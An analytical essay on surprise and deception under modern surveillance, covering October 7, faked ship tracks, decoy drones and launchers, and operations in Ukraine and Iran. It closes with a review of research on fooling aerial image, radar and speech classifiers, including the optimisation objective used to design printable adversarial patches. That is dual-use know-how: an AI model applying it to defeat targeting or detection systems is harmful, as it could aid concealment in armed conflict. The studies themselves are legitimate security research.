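The last warning came when Hamas members in Gaza activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give them better reception inside Israel. According to Shin Bet's own inquiry, summarised by Michigan Public (2025), they activated 45 cards gradually from the evening of 5 October until two hours before the attack. Shin Bet reported that, together with other signs, this "could point to Hamas offensive activity".

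Its officers then set the sign aside, because Hamas had activated a similar number of cards at the same time the year before and nothing had followed. Comparing a count with the previous year's is a sensible precaution against a slow build-up, but this comparison used only the number of cards and left out everything else that had changed in a year, including the drills V had described.

At about half past one in the morning, Shin Bet and the army's Southern Command alerted the office of Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff. His staff woke him two hours later. He asked military intelligence to review its information again, but with scepticism towards the idea that Hamas didn't want war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader. At half past four the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and the agency sent a small team south.

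According to Ynet's *Netanyahu denies responsibility for October 7 failures*, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said that participants in a meeting led by the head of Shin Bet had decided against broad preparations for fear of a miscalculation. He has an obvious interest in blaming the security services. But any observer faces the risk he describes, because the other side is also watching and may mistake an alert for the start of an attack.

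The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that with an hour's notice he could have put village security squads on alert and had his fighters outside and equipped.

### Deception, belief, technology or missing spies

Israel had good evidence of an attack. A panel of retired officers that reviewed the army's investigations found that the army had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but hadn't interpreted it properly, i24NEWS reports. The panel spent five months on 25 internal investigations, according to Ynet. Deception could therefore have been decisive only if something Hamas planted had led Israel to reject the evidence it held.

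Officers who rejected the warnings said that Hamas wasn't capable of such an attack, that its drills were for show, that it gained too much economically from calm, that more intelligence would arrive in time, and that Hamas had activated SIM cards before. Hamas's restraint and its exercises may well have encouraged some of these views. But in the rejections on record, no officer cited a reassuring message or an agent's report, the two items in the story that would most clearly be planted data.

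The belief that Israel had deterred Hamas explains more. Officials recorded this belief before the attack, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on memory. In December 2021 the head of military intelligence said Hamas was increasingly committed to governing. Ten days before the attack, Netanyahu, the defence minister and the heads of the army and Shin Bet agreed that Hamas didn't want an escalation. According to The Media Line's *Netanyahu Releases 55-Page Response on October 7, Points to Intelligence Assessments*, Netanyahu has since released a summary of an assessment from 3 October 2023 and says the assessment didn't mention a planned invasion. His critics call the release selective.

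This belief also helps explain the cuts, because a service that thinks Hamas does not want to fight has little reason to pay people to listen to the group's radios at night. It also explains why officers dismissed interceptions, a captured plan, a human source and the border soldiers' reports, even though these came by quite different routes. Israelis called such a belief a "concept" after 1973, when a similar conviction about Egypt and Syria preceded another surprise attack.

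Israeli leaders also underestimated Hamas's capability. Hanauer and Connell say the leaders expected any invasion to involve a few dozen fighters, and DW reports that planners had prepared for up to eight crossing points when Hamas had more than 60. The two mistakes reinforced each other, because officers who were sure that Hamas didn't want a war dismissed its training as a show, and officers who thought Hamas weak saw no reason to ask what it wanted. Zitun quotes the army's investigation as saying that analysts had insisted on distinguishing between capabilities and intentions. The distinction is sound, but it did harm here if people used a confident guess about intentions as a reason not to study capabilities.

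A fixed belief can explain almost any surprise after the event, since somebody must have believed the wrong thing. Hanauer and Connell also rely heavily on press reports, and people whose warnings went unheeded had more reason to talk to reporters than people who had raised false alarms. Even so, the dated statements and written rejections make this the best-supported explanation. If it is right, planted messages would have reinforced an existing belief, which according to JNS had been the official assessment since May 2021.

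There is good evidence that Israel relied too heavily on technology to defend the Gaza border, but not that it relied too heavily on technology to foresee an attack. Commanders thought the wall made a large garrison unnecessary. On the morning of the attack, Hamas used drones to blow up the communications masts and remote guns, and survivors said their screens went dark almost in the same second. SBS's *'Complete failure'* reports that the army's investigation concluded that Israel had relied too heavily on intelligence, barriers and defensive measures alone. This reliance explains why so few soldiers stood in the attackers' way. It explains little about why analysts had expected no attack in the preceding weeks, because the wall could never have given more than a few minutes' notice.

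The other meaning is that Israel trusted software to do its analysis. New Lines argues that human bias got into the sorting algorithms and that analysts treated the results as objective, which made unusual information easier to miss. That could well have happened, but the article gives no example of a message or report that an algorithm filtered out.

Better human sources might have helped Israel learn what Hamas's leaders intended, which was the hardest thing to learn from sensors. Israel had lost easy access to Gaza after it withdrew its settlers in 2005 and Hamas took over two years later. Ami Ayalon, a former head of Shin Bet, said that human sources "did not deliver the goods". But one source did report a date close to that of the attack, and his report never left the agency. A spy would also have had to reach the few leaders who knew the plan, and Hamas might have turned any new agent.

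### Whether any software was deceived

It has not been established whether Hamas misled any automated system. A program might have processed the planted messages and scored the risk of attack as low. It might instead have missed genuine warning signs without being deceived, or raised an alert that somebody dismissed. It is also possible that no program judged Hamas's intentions and that people made that judgement entirely themselves.

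The public accounts are mostly about what people did. Officers read Jericho Wall and didn't believe it. V wrote her own warnings and a superior rejected them. Israeli intelligence detected the SIM card activations and officers explained them away, though it isn't publicly known whether software or a person noticed them first. A machine's role matters most for the planted messages, but the officials who described them said only that Israeli intelligence believed them. They didn't say whether a program had sorted or scored the messages first. The systems' internal records could settle this, but any that survive are secret.

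The official inquiries have also left large gaps. The army investigated itself and, as Benson points out, didn't examine political leaders' decisions. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that Zamir, who had predicted the AI superpower and was by then chief of staff, called for a broader investigation after receiving the panel's report. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, had begun his own examination. In 2026 the High Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority, and the ruling will halt several of his audits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Englman exceeded authority in October 7 probe, High Court rules*.

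A state commission of inquiry could obtain evidence that journalists can't and compel witnesses to appear. Netanyahu has refused to set one up, arguing that it would be biased. On 25 November 2026, Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill that would create one. The bill has to pass three more votes, and the commission would then have a year to publish its first report.

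## Deception under surveillance around Ukraine and Iran, 2021 to 2026

Most public information about Gaza comes from Israel, the side that Hamas surprised. Around Ukraine and Iran, some deceivers have described their own methods, and outsiders have found false data and the wreckage of decoys. This is good evidence of what was falsified but weaker evidence of who believed it, and it includes almost nothing about how software assessed the false data or decoys.

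### False positions

USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* (2021) reported that, in June 2021, somebody faked the tracks of two NATO warships on a public ship-tracking site. The tracks showed Britain's HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa near midnight and sailing to within two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The site took its positions from AIS broadcasts, and AIS has no built-in check that a message comes from the ship it names.

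On 4 and 5 February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false, according to SkyTruth's *Systematic data analysis reveals false vessel tracks* (2021). An analyst, Bjorn Bergman, found false signals for nearly a hundred ships, almost all of them military. In an interview carried by SDPB (2021), a public broadcaster in South Dakota, he said that many of the tracks put American and European ships in the waters off Crimea, and that someone had put some effort into them. The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?* reports that fakes were confirmed for 15 ships from seven countries. The evidence for the others is that their data shows the same pattern.

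Sometimes the only sign that a ship's track is fake is that the voyage is implausible. TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes a track that showed the destroyer USS Ross off Crimea when it had never left port. A Ukrainian patrol boat also appeared there, and TWZ judged that track false because a lone patrol boat was very unlikely to go so close to Russian forces. That inference is sensible, but a forger who knows how a navy operates can avoid detection by inventing a plausible voyage.

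No one has publicly established who made the tracks. The editor of a blog that reposted the USNI story blamed Russia, while Bergman attributed them only to "someone". Russia can watch its own coast by radar, so its navy probably wasn't the intended audience. The fakes could have been meant for the public, or for any software that collects AIS data without checking it.

Fakes like these also make true reports less useful. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a NATO warship is off Sevastopol on a given day. If the tracking site would show one 95% of the time when it is there and 1% of the time when it isn't, a report on the site raises her estimate to 49%. Once she knows about the forgeries, she might raise the chance of a false report to 20%, and the same report would then raise her estimate to only about 5%. Within a week of the false track, Russia claimed that its warships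 had fired warning shots at the real Defender in the same region.

A ship's own crew can also falsify its position. The tanker Skipper, which US forces later intercepted, was near the Iranian coast one July when outside interference with satellite navigation made ships appear to sail in circles for about half an hour. A few hours later, its operators probably began falsifying its position themselves, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). The clearest evidence is a satellite radar image of the broadcast position on 6 July, which shows no ship, although the Skipper is 333 metres long and should have been clearly visible. A second source works well here because the crew could change the broadcast but not the radar image.

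In June 2025, after the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that some B-2 bombers had flown west over the Pacific as decoys while seven others flew east towards Iran with as little radio traffic as possible. Hobbyists who track aircraft online spotted the western group, and news organisations reported bombers heading towards Guam. The aircraft and their route were real, and observers were wrong only about their purpose. Radar therefore wouldn't have exposed the feint, and a better sensor would have made the false story more convincing.

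Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) credits deception with keeping Iran "clueless" about where and when the B-2 bombers would strike, but cites no Iranian evidence. Iran might have failed to detect the bombers even without the decoys that flew west, because the B-2 is hard to see on radar and Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for more than a week.

### Decoy drones and dummy launchers

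Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. A soldier who fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded the decoy company Fog Defence describes them in an article for War on the Rocks. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and makes a small drone look similar to an armed Shahed on radar. He cites media reports that decoys made up half the drones in these attacks.

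If 50 armed drones approach a city whose defenders have 60 interceptors, and each interceptor always hits its target, the defenders can shoot down all 50. If 50 decoys fly with the armed drones and the defenders cannot tell them apart, the interceptors will on average hit 30 armed drones and 30 decoys, and 20 armed drones will get through. Russia gets this advantage even if the defenders know that half the targets are fake.

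In the 2026 war, Iran's dummy launchers have made it harder for the United States to assess what its strikes achieved. The New York Times reported on 3 April that, according to US intelligence, Iran had deployed many decoys and analysts didn't know how many of the launchers they had seen hit were real. Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* summarizes this briefly, and *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck* adds that Iran could quickly dig launchers out of bunkers that looked damaged. *ABD istihbaratı İran'ın gücünü ölçemiyor*, a fuller account in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, cites US officials who said Washington had no estimate of how many launchers Iran owned before the war.

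Without that number, even a perfect count of wrecks wouldn't show how many launchers were left. For illustration, suppose analysts saw 200 apparent launchers destroyed, 20% to 60% of them were dummies, and Iran started with 300 to 500 real ones. The strikes would have destroyed 80 to 160 real launchers, leaving Iran with 140 to 420. It could have lost more than half of its launchers or only about a sixth.

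White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90%. That fall alone couldn't show whether Iran had too few launchers left to fire more or was choosing to hold some back for a long war. Unnamed American officials thought it was keeping some in bunkers and caves for that reason.

Later estimates were less favourable to the White House. CNN had reported in the spring that Iran still had about half of its launchers. By May, US intelligence estimated that Iran had about 75% of its mobile launchers, according to a Washington Post report cited in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Iran had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile storage and launch facilities. Part of the change may reflect Iran digging out buried launchers between April and May rather than better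 intelligence.

Decoys caused only some of the confusion. *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (Solmaz, 2026) reports that, according to Israeli officials, many strikes only collapsed the entrances to underground bases and left the weapons inside intact. An analyst could read too much into an accurate satellite picture of a collapsed entrance without Iran having to fake anything. Igloo White's truck counts went wrong in a similar way.

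The best-known Iranian decoys may not exist. Posts shared thousands of times claimed that Iran had bought inflatable tanks from China, or had 900,000 of them, and showed one inflating. The National identifies the videos as fairly obvious AI fakes, though inflatable tanks exist and armies are thought to have used some in Ukraine. Stories that Iran painted aircraft shapes on the ground to attract missiles are unverified.

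An AI image can be fake while the claim it illustrates is true. Jeremy Binnie of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told The National that an AI mock-up of a damaged American naval base in Bahrain closely matched the real damage. An analyst who detected the forgery and concluded that the base was unharmed would be wrong. Such claims have also become harder to check because, according to Binnie, the US government effectively told satellite companies not to publish images of the region related to the war. Iranian sources published some instead, and enough of these had proved genuine to give them some credibility.

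### What a decoy costs and what it uses up

War on the Rocks reports that Russia's decoy drones cost less than $10,000 each. A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, and a $500,000 missile costs 50 times as much as a $10,000 drone. Ukraine developed cheaper weapons partly for this reason. Its Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, a quarter of the price of a decoy near the top of the range, or half if it takes two Stings to bring the decoy down.

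High-end inflatable decoy vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000. The US Defense Department paid $216,717 for one version of the Javelin anti-tank missile in 2021, more than twice the price of even the most expensive of these decoys. But most of the weapons used against vehicles in Ukraine are far cheaper. A small attack drone with a thermal camera cost about $2,500 in 2024. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, puts the current price at $400 without the explosive or any special sensor.

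| Weapon spent on the decoy | Price | Number needed to match a $10,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missile (illustrative price) | $500,000 | 1 is already 50 times the cost |
| Javelin missile, 2021 | $216,717 | 1 is already about 22 times the cost |
| Drone with thermal camera, 2024 | $2,500 | 4 |
| Mass-produced drone, without explosive or special sensor | $400 | 25 |

An inflatable tank is unlikely to survive 25 hits. To make the enemy waste more than it costs, a ground decoy would have to sell for a fraction of $400, and the Fog Defence founder says no documentation shows decoys that cheap in use. (He sells decoys, so he would have good reason to mention them.)

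Comparing the two prices also ignores the value of the equipment that the decoy protects. Suppose a $3 million launcher stands among four $10,000 dummies, and the enemy has one missile and can't tell them apart. The chance of losing the launcher falls from 100% to 20%, an expected saving of $2.4 million for $40,000. If the enemy instead has five $400 drones that always hit, he can strike all five objects for $2,000. The dummies then save nothing, though they may give the crew a few minutes to drive away. Cheap drones therefore weaken both arguments for decoys, and a drone with a camera can also fly close enough to inspect each object.

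The Fog Defence founder accepts that an expensive decoy can still be worthwhile if it opens a route for an attack or keeps the enemy looking in the wrong place. This is reasonable, but such benefits are much harder to measure than the price of a missile, and a seller of decoys can always say that his product had some intangible benefit.

### Making preparations look ordinary

On the night before Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Israeli generals did not park in their usual spaces at military headquarters in Tel Aviv, in case Iranian spotters were watching the car park. In the preceding days, while Israel prepared to launch its jets from Ramat David, a base in the north, American warplanes stood in plain view in the south of the country to distract Iran, which was perhaps following them through Chinese satellite images. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are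 weapons in the Iran war* attributes this account to one senior Israeli defence official, who spoke anonymously.

Hiding the cars was denial, since it removed a sign that the generals were working late. Parking the jets was closer to deception. The jets were real, like the bombers over the Pacific, and a satellite company would have helped Israel by publishing an accurate picture of them. Chinese firms such as MizarVision were advertising this kind of picture.

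The official's account doesn't show whether Iran noticed the jets or drew any conclusion from them. Doron Hadar, a reserve colonel who used to help run Israel's influence operations, told NPR that the usual aim is to make a rival think "that the moment is not coming soon". Iran may have believed that for other reasons. American space and cyber operations disrupted Iran's communications and sensors as the attack began, so a slow response wouldn't prove that Iran had believed anything false.

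While Israel worried about people watching its car park, it was watching traffic in Iran. The same official said that hacked traffic cameras in Tehran had helped Israel locate Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before it killed him. An Israeli journalist who covers cyber security thought it very likely that Israel had used advanced software to combine such data. Nobody has described comparable software on the Iranian side, though a person watching a car park wouldn't need it.

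A longer deception preceded Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and its aim was to keep Russia from acting. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine told only a handful of senior officers about the plan, spread the story that it couldn't attack before 2025, and moved units to the border under the pretence of training or exchanging equipment. Ukraine had raided the area before, and rumours of a coming Russian offensive there gave its troops another apparent reason to be near the border. An analyst who saw them arrive had several innocent explanations, and Russia's belief that Ukraine was exhausted made these more attractive.

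Ukraine also jammed Russian communications and intelligence systems. So although Russia was clearly surprised, its surprise can't be credited entirely to the cover story.

### Messages that make the enemy move

On the night of 5 January 2025, the future founder of Fog Defence was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench the next day, but nobody at the post knew whether Ukrainians or Russians held it. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help.

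Two minutes later, a drone with a thermal camera showed three figures, one of them unarmed, coming out of a bunker. They began to search the trench. He concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position to check, apparently with a prisoner.

The message worked as a test because soldiers don't often leave a bunker at night with a drone overhead. Suppose the command post initially thought there was a 50% chance that the Russians held the trench. Suppose also that the call had a 60% chance of bringing someone out if they did, and that the drone had a 2% chance of detecting similar movement if they didn't. Seeing movement would then raise the probability that the Russians held the trench to about 97%. Seeing no one would lower it only to 29%, because the Russians might have missed the call or recognised the trick.

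This is one man's recollection, but unlike in most stories of deception, the deceiver saw the response almost at once, through a drone whose picture the Russians had no obvious way to falsify. Because the Russians were eavesdropping, he could test how they would react to what they overheard. He says his unit later used the same method to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

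American decoys may be doing something similar over Iran. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* that wreckage found in 2026 is the clearest evidence yet that US forces are using the ADM-160 there. The ADM-160 is a small unmanned aircraft that imitates a larger one on radar. A crew that switches on its radar to track the decoy reveals the radar's position. If the crew keeps the radar off to avoid this, it risks ignoring a real bomber.

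In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded Ukrainian voices. Ground robots then attacked from a direction the Russians weren't expecting and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldiers crossing the line. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) presents this as a mixture of old and new methods. The old method was to deceive Russian soldiers who heard the recordings. The paper also quotes American doctrine, which treats the enemy's sensors as a way to deceive the commander, and not normally as the target.

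The Fog Defence founder wants doctrine to go further and target the whole chain of sensing, classification and decision. His most ambitious example is Operation Vivaldi of September 2026, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps recaptured the settlement of Nove and the surrounding heights. The corps first struck Russian electronic warfare systems and drone pilots. Then it feinted, using false signals and stories that fitted together, while a special unit worked to create "a picture on the battlefield that does not correspond to the reality". He describes this as reflexive control, the Soviet idea of leading an opponent to reason his way to the wrong decision.

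Andriy Biletsky, who commands the corps, called deception a key factor in its success. His deputy said that jammers and direction finders had helped suppress around 20,000 Russian drones. An army that loses that many drones can't see much, and would probably have struggled even against an attack with no feint. No Russian account shows what the Russian commanders believed, and the officers who ran the operation made the Ukrainian claims within weeks of it.

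At Pokrovsk the founder saw people react, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". Like Simpson, he thinks retraining would probably soon end any early advantage over a model. In the worst case, the model rejects the decoy and the deceiver has wasted only a little of the model's capacity or an analyst's attention.

### The warning that Russia would invade

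The United States read Russia's intention correctly before the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In early December 2021, American officials said publicly that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. They later warned that Russia might stage an attack on its own side as a pretext. On 18 February, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

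Satellite images of the troops, which anyone could buy, couldn't alone have justified American confidence that Russia would invade Ukraine, because Russia would also have sent troops if it were bluffing. American officials said they also had intelligence on Russia's plans, which later press accounts attributed to intercepted communications and human sources. In late January 2022, Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, which is hard to explain as part of an exercise. Each of these made a bluff less likely, and together they were stronger evidence of an invasion than more tanks would have been.

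Russia tried to obscure its intentions by calling the build-up an exercise and announcing on 15 February that some units were going home. Commercial images and Western intelligence showed little sign of a withdrawal. The American analysts were right to give more weight to the army than to the announcement, because keeping an army in the field through the winter was far more expensive than issuing a statement.

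Many governments still doubted the warning. Russia had massed troops in the spring of 2021 and then pulled many of them back. The United States kept most of its evidence secret to protect its sources, and in 2003 it had gone to war in Iraq over weapons that didn't exist. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried publicly that talk of war was causing panic and harming the economy.

General Thierry Burkhard, France's armed forces chief, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had doubted Russia would invade Ukraine because it thought conquest would have a monstrous cost and Russia had other options. The war has shown that this was a good estimate, but French intelligence was wrong to assume that Putin would make the same calculation.

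The American success was also incomplete. Many US officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, so they judged Russia's intent better than its capability. Israel misjudged both the intent and the capability of Hamas. The public accounts don't establish how much software contributed to either part of the American assessment.

CSIS's *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World* argues that satellites, drones and social media have made surprise harder to achieve but not obsolete. Russia's invasion and the Kursk attack both fit this argument. Russia needed months of preparation and an army too large to hide, while Ukraine used a much smaller force in Kursk and told very few people. But one correct warning is little evidence of how often such warnings are right, just as famous deceptions can't show how often deception succeeds.

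### What field reports leave out

The United States used Maven, its main targeting software, throughout its campaign against Iran, and struck an unknown number of dummy launchers. According to O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. It is unclear whether the dummies fooled Maven, because a commander may have struck an object that the software had marked as a possible decoy, or a pilot may have found it without Maven.

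Even a full count of the wreckage wouldn't show how well a classifier told dummies from real targets. Suppose strikes destroyed 40 dummies because a classifier had labelled them as real. The classifier would have rejected 90% of the dummies it saw if Iran had put 400 in view, but only 20% if Iran had put out 50. Only Iran knows how many dummies it deployed, and only the United States has the classifier's scores.

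The Americans may not know how well the software did either. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The New York Times report suggests that nobody could check for many of the launchers. Even American legislators know little. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, quotes a senator saying she had no reason to believe AI was involved in targeting at all, but needed to know for a fact.

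Identifying a false detection may not reveal its cause. In *Sorting Through the Noise*, an essay on the false ship tracks of 2021, Murphy points out that a phantom ship may come from an enemy's trick or an ordinary error in the algorithm. He also warns that a deceiver can learn from a visible reaction which tricks work, and advises commanders to correct such errors quietly. A navy that follows this advice will never announce that its software detected a ship that wasn't there, so the lack of public cases is poor evidence that deployed systems are hard to fool.

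## Experiments on fooling image and signal recognition

Reports from Ukraine and Iran rarely include the score that a classifier gave a fake object. Researchers who run their own models know which inputs they altered and can see every score. Most of their experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained model misread them.

### From pixels to a score

A detector receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by weights it learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a score between 0 and 1 that the software compares with its threshold. Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture in which metal objects look bright. Researchers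 usually give that picture to the same kind of network, as if it were a black-and-white photograph.

A hypothetical single-layer model illustrates how a tiny change can alter a label. Its input is 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice, moves the total by only 0.0001. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total can reduce it by 1. A total of 0.5, which a standard conversion turns into a score of 0.62, becomes −0.5, or a score of 0.38, and the car's score falls below a threshold of 0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01. Real networks are more complex than a simple sum, but they respond to small changes in roughly the same way, and an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which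 way to change each pixel.

An attacker on the ground can't adjust the pixels in an enemy's camera. He can print a pattern and put it on a car roof, though, and look for the pattern that does the most damage. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, searched for a pattern P that made this sum as small as possible:

L(P) = max S(P) + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

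S(P) is the set of scores the detector produces when the pattern is in the picture. Lowering the highest one, max S(P), lowers the detector's confidence that the picture contains any car. NPS(P) grows as the colours move away from those a printer can produce, and TV(P) grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weights δ and γ set how much of the pattern's effect on the detector the attacker gives up to make it smooth and printable. The researchers also varied the pattern's size, angle and brightness during the search and added simulated weather, so that it would work in more than one photograph.

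### Printed patterns on real vehicles

The 2021 experiment was one of the first to test such patterns outdoors from above. The researchers photographed a street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Some cars had a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. Others had three printed strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around them. In the example photographs, the detector's scores for cars fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40. But the researchers knew everything about the detector, and they had designed the patterns using photographs of the same street and car park.

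The best place for a pattern on a computer may not be the best place outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that when they pasted patterns into photographs, strips around the car lowered its score by 86% on average and a roof pattern by 73%. In the real street, roof patterns lowered average scores by 66% to 80%, but the strips managed only 25% and 57% in two tests. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on lying in exactly the right place, while a roof pattern moves with the car. In the car park, one roof pattern lowered the score by only 25%, which would leave a car that began at 0.9 with about 0.67. (These outdoor figures are probably the 2021 measurements, since Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues for them and the scenes, heights and sheet sizes match.)

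Covering part of a car also confuses a detector, whatever the pattern. Researchers often measure how well a detector finds and places objects by its mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the optimised roof pattern reduced mAP from 56 to 6, but a random pattern also reduced it to 20. Simulated weather alone reduced it to 34. Woo and Lee conclude that designing patterns with weather included didn't make them more effective, because those patterns lowered the scores by less. However, those patterns reduced mAP more in every comparison, so whether including weather helps depends on the measure.

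*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes a less successful outdoor test. They drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tried three detection models and again assumed that the attacker knew each one completely. Patterns added digitally cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patterns had some effect at 100 feet, where the models detected the Jeep as two objects, but those detections would still direct an analyst to it. Above about that height, the printed patterns stopped working.

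### Height, angle and detail

A pattern can work only if the camera picks up its detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this in a simulated city, where they could place the camera exactly. They designed a decal 2 metres square for the top of a vehicle, using only colours their printer could reproduce. With the camera almost directly overhead, the decal made one model lose 69% of the vehicles at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% above 50 metres. It never worked when the camera was angled more than 60 degrees from the vertical. These rates come from one box truck and two pickups, so they could be quite different for other vehicles.

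Height matters here mainly because the decal covers fewer pixels when photographed from farther up. The researchers designed it for images in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so it was about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same decal would be 7 pixels wide, and it would have to be nearly 11 metres across to show the same detail. A powerful lens could capture that detail from much farther away. Sharper cameras bought to identify vehicles therefore also make a printed pattern more likely to work.

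That model labels every pixel in a picture. Shrestha and colleagues also tried four detectors that draw boxes around objects, and these were much harder to fool. The adversarial decal made them miss 3% to 5% of vehicles, but an ordinary decal of the same size made them miss 1% to 5%. Researchers who didn't test an ordinary decal would have attributed nearly all of those misses to the adversarial pattern.

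The researchers then printed the decal, put it on die-cast model cars and photographed them at distances that corresponded to the simulated heights. All 21 attempts failed. If the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 straight failures would still occur 5% of the time, so the test gives good evidence only against higher rates. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying this result to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

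The study also suggests why demonstrations can look better than field results. A demonstration can use a pattern designed for one picture, but the pattern on a lorry's roof can't be changed for every photograph. Printable patterns designed separately for each of 24 pictures worked every time, while a single pattern meant for all vehicles worked in 42% of those pictures.

### What the attacker has to know

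In a white-box attack, the attacker has an exact copy of the model, while in a black-box attack he doesn't, so he might design the attack on a substitute and hope it also works on the original. Zhang and colleagues compared the two using a small model that sorted tiny pictures into ten kinds of object with 73% accuracy, where random guessing would give 10%. A white-box attack reduced the accuracy to 8%. An attacker who guessed the model's design wrongly and had to collect his own training data still reduced it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore protected it very little, though these attacks could alter every pixel, which a pattern on a roof can't do.

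The effect of physical patterns may depend more on the model being attacked. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal partly against the model SegFormer-B0, which lost 13% of vehicles across all the heights and angles tested. A larger model from the same family lost 2%, and an unrelated model, an outlier, lost 77%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the enemy uses can't tell which of these results to expect.

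*ColorFD* (2026) reports that its black-box attack on aerial and satellite image detectors matched or beat leading white-box attacks in digital tests. The attacker queries the model with altered images and uses its responses to choose the next alteration. This is possible with a commercial product, but an attacker is unlikely to be able to submit thousands of trial images to an enemy's military system. The physical test used coloured paper in a controlled set-up, so it doesn't establish how well the method works in the field.

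### Radar and speech

Unlike a printed pattern, a metal corner reflector affects radar. It sends a pulse straight back towards its source, and one only a foot wide can look as bright as a very large object. Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on military vehicles in radar images. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 57 to 32 when a reflector sat in the middle of each vehicle, but didn't change when the reflectors were scattered at random. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought its mAP back up to 56.

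The retraining result is encouraging, but the defender knew exactly which trick to prepare for. The simulation also left out larger reflectors, which could probably hide a vehicle completely. But a bright patch in an empty field might prompt the observer to send an aircraft with a camera.

For intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop software from recognising the speaker. On recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, the software was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, while plain static reduced it to 56%. Lowering the sampling rate slightly, which listeners wouldn't notice, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, which it does very well on a computer. In one example, software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", though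 a person still heard the original.

The attack failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, because the added noise destroyed the alteration. They cite a newer black-box method that succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests through the air, but those tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. They consider speech the area where adversarial attacks are closest to being useful in the field.

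### RAND's verdict

Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies. An enemy who wanted to change pixels directly would have to break into the network first, and could do worse things once inside. An enemy who used printed patterns couldn't choose the height or angle of a drone's view. The researchers estimate that patterns might have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances, which would rule out hiding anything that moves.

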